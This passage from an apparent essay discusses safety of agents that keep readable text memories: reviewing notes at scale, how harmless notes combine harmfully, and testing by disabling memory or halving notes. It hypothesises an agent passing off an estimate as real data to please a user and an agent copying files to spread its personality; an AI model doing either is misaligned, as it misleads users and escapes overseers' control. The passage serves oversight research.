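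*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* similarly rates the risks it describes as much more severe when a system stores what it learns in a form that nobody can read, and when there is no limit on how far the system can drift. With text, a second model can check every note for worrying changes. An agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them better, if it is honest. A reader's comment under the essay adds that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal more about its values than its answers do. But text is easy to copy, so an agent that tried to spread its personality would need only a few files, not a huge set of weights.

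Readable notes are of little use if there are too many to read. The agent in the earlier example that filled its context window in 50 days would have written about 375,000 words of memories. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 25 hours to get through them. Another model could read them in minutes, but it might share the agent's blind spots.

Notes can also be harmless one by one and harmful together. Consider three that the London agent might save:

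- The user wants the report to fit on one page.
- Leeds often sends its figures late, and last month's estimate was close enough.
- The user found the list of missing figures distracting.

Each note is reasonable, and a reviewer would probably approve all three. Together, they could lead the agent to put an estimate for Leeds in the report without saying it is an estimate. A set of 200 notes contains 19,900 pairs and over 1.3 million groups of three, so nobody can check every combination by reading. This example is invented, and how often such combinations cause trouble in practice is an open question.

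A user who suspects a problem can check the agent's behaviour instead. Jain and colleagues suggest that a system could detect sycophancy by comparing its answer with the one it gives without any context. The London user can do the same by running the agent with memory turned off, for example before an expensive purchase. If the warning about Leeds appears only in the report written without the notes, something in the notes is suppressing it.

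To find which notes cause a problem, the user can switch off half of them and try again, then halve the suspect half, and so on. If a single note is responsible, about eight rounds are enough for 200 notes. When several notes cause the problem only in combination, the search can stall, because splitting them up means neither half causes it alone. The user then has to remove notes one at a time, and the agent's output will improve whenever any note in the combination is missing.
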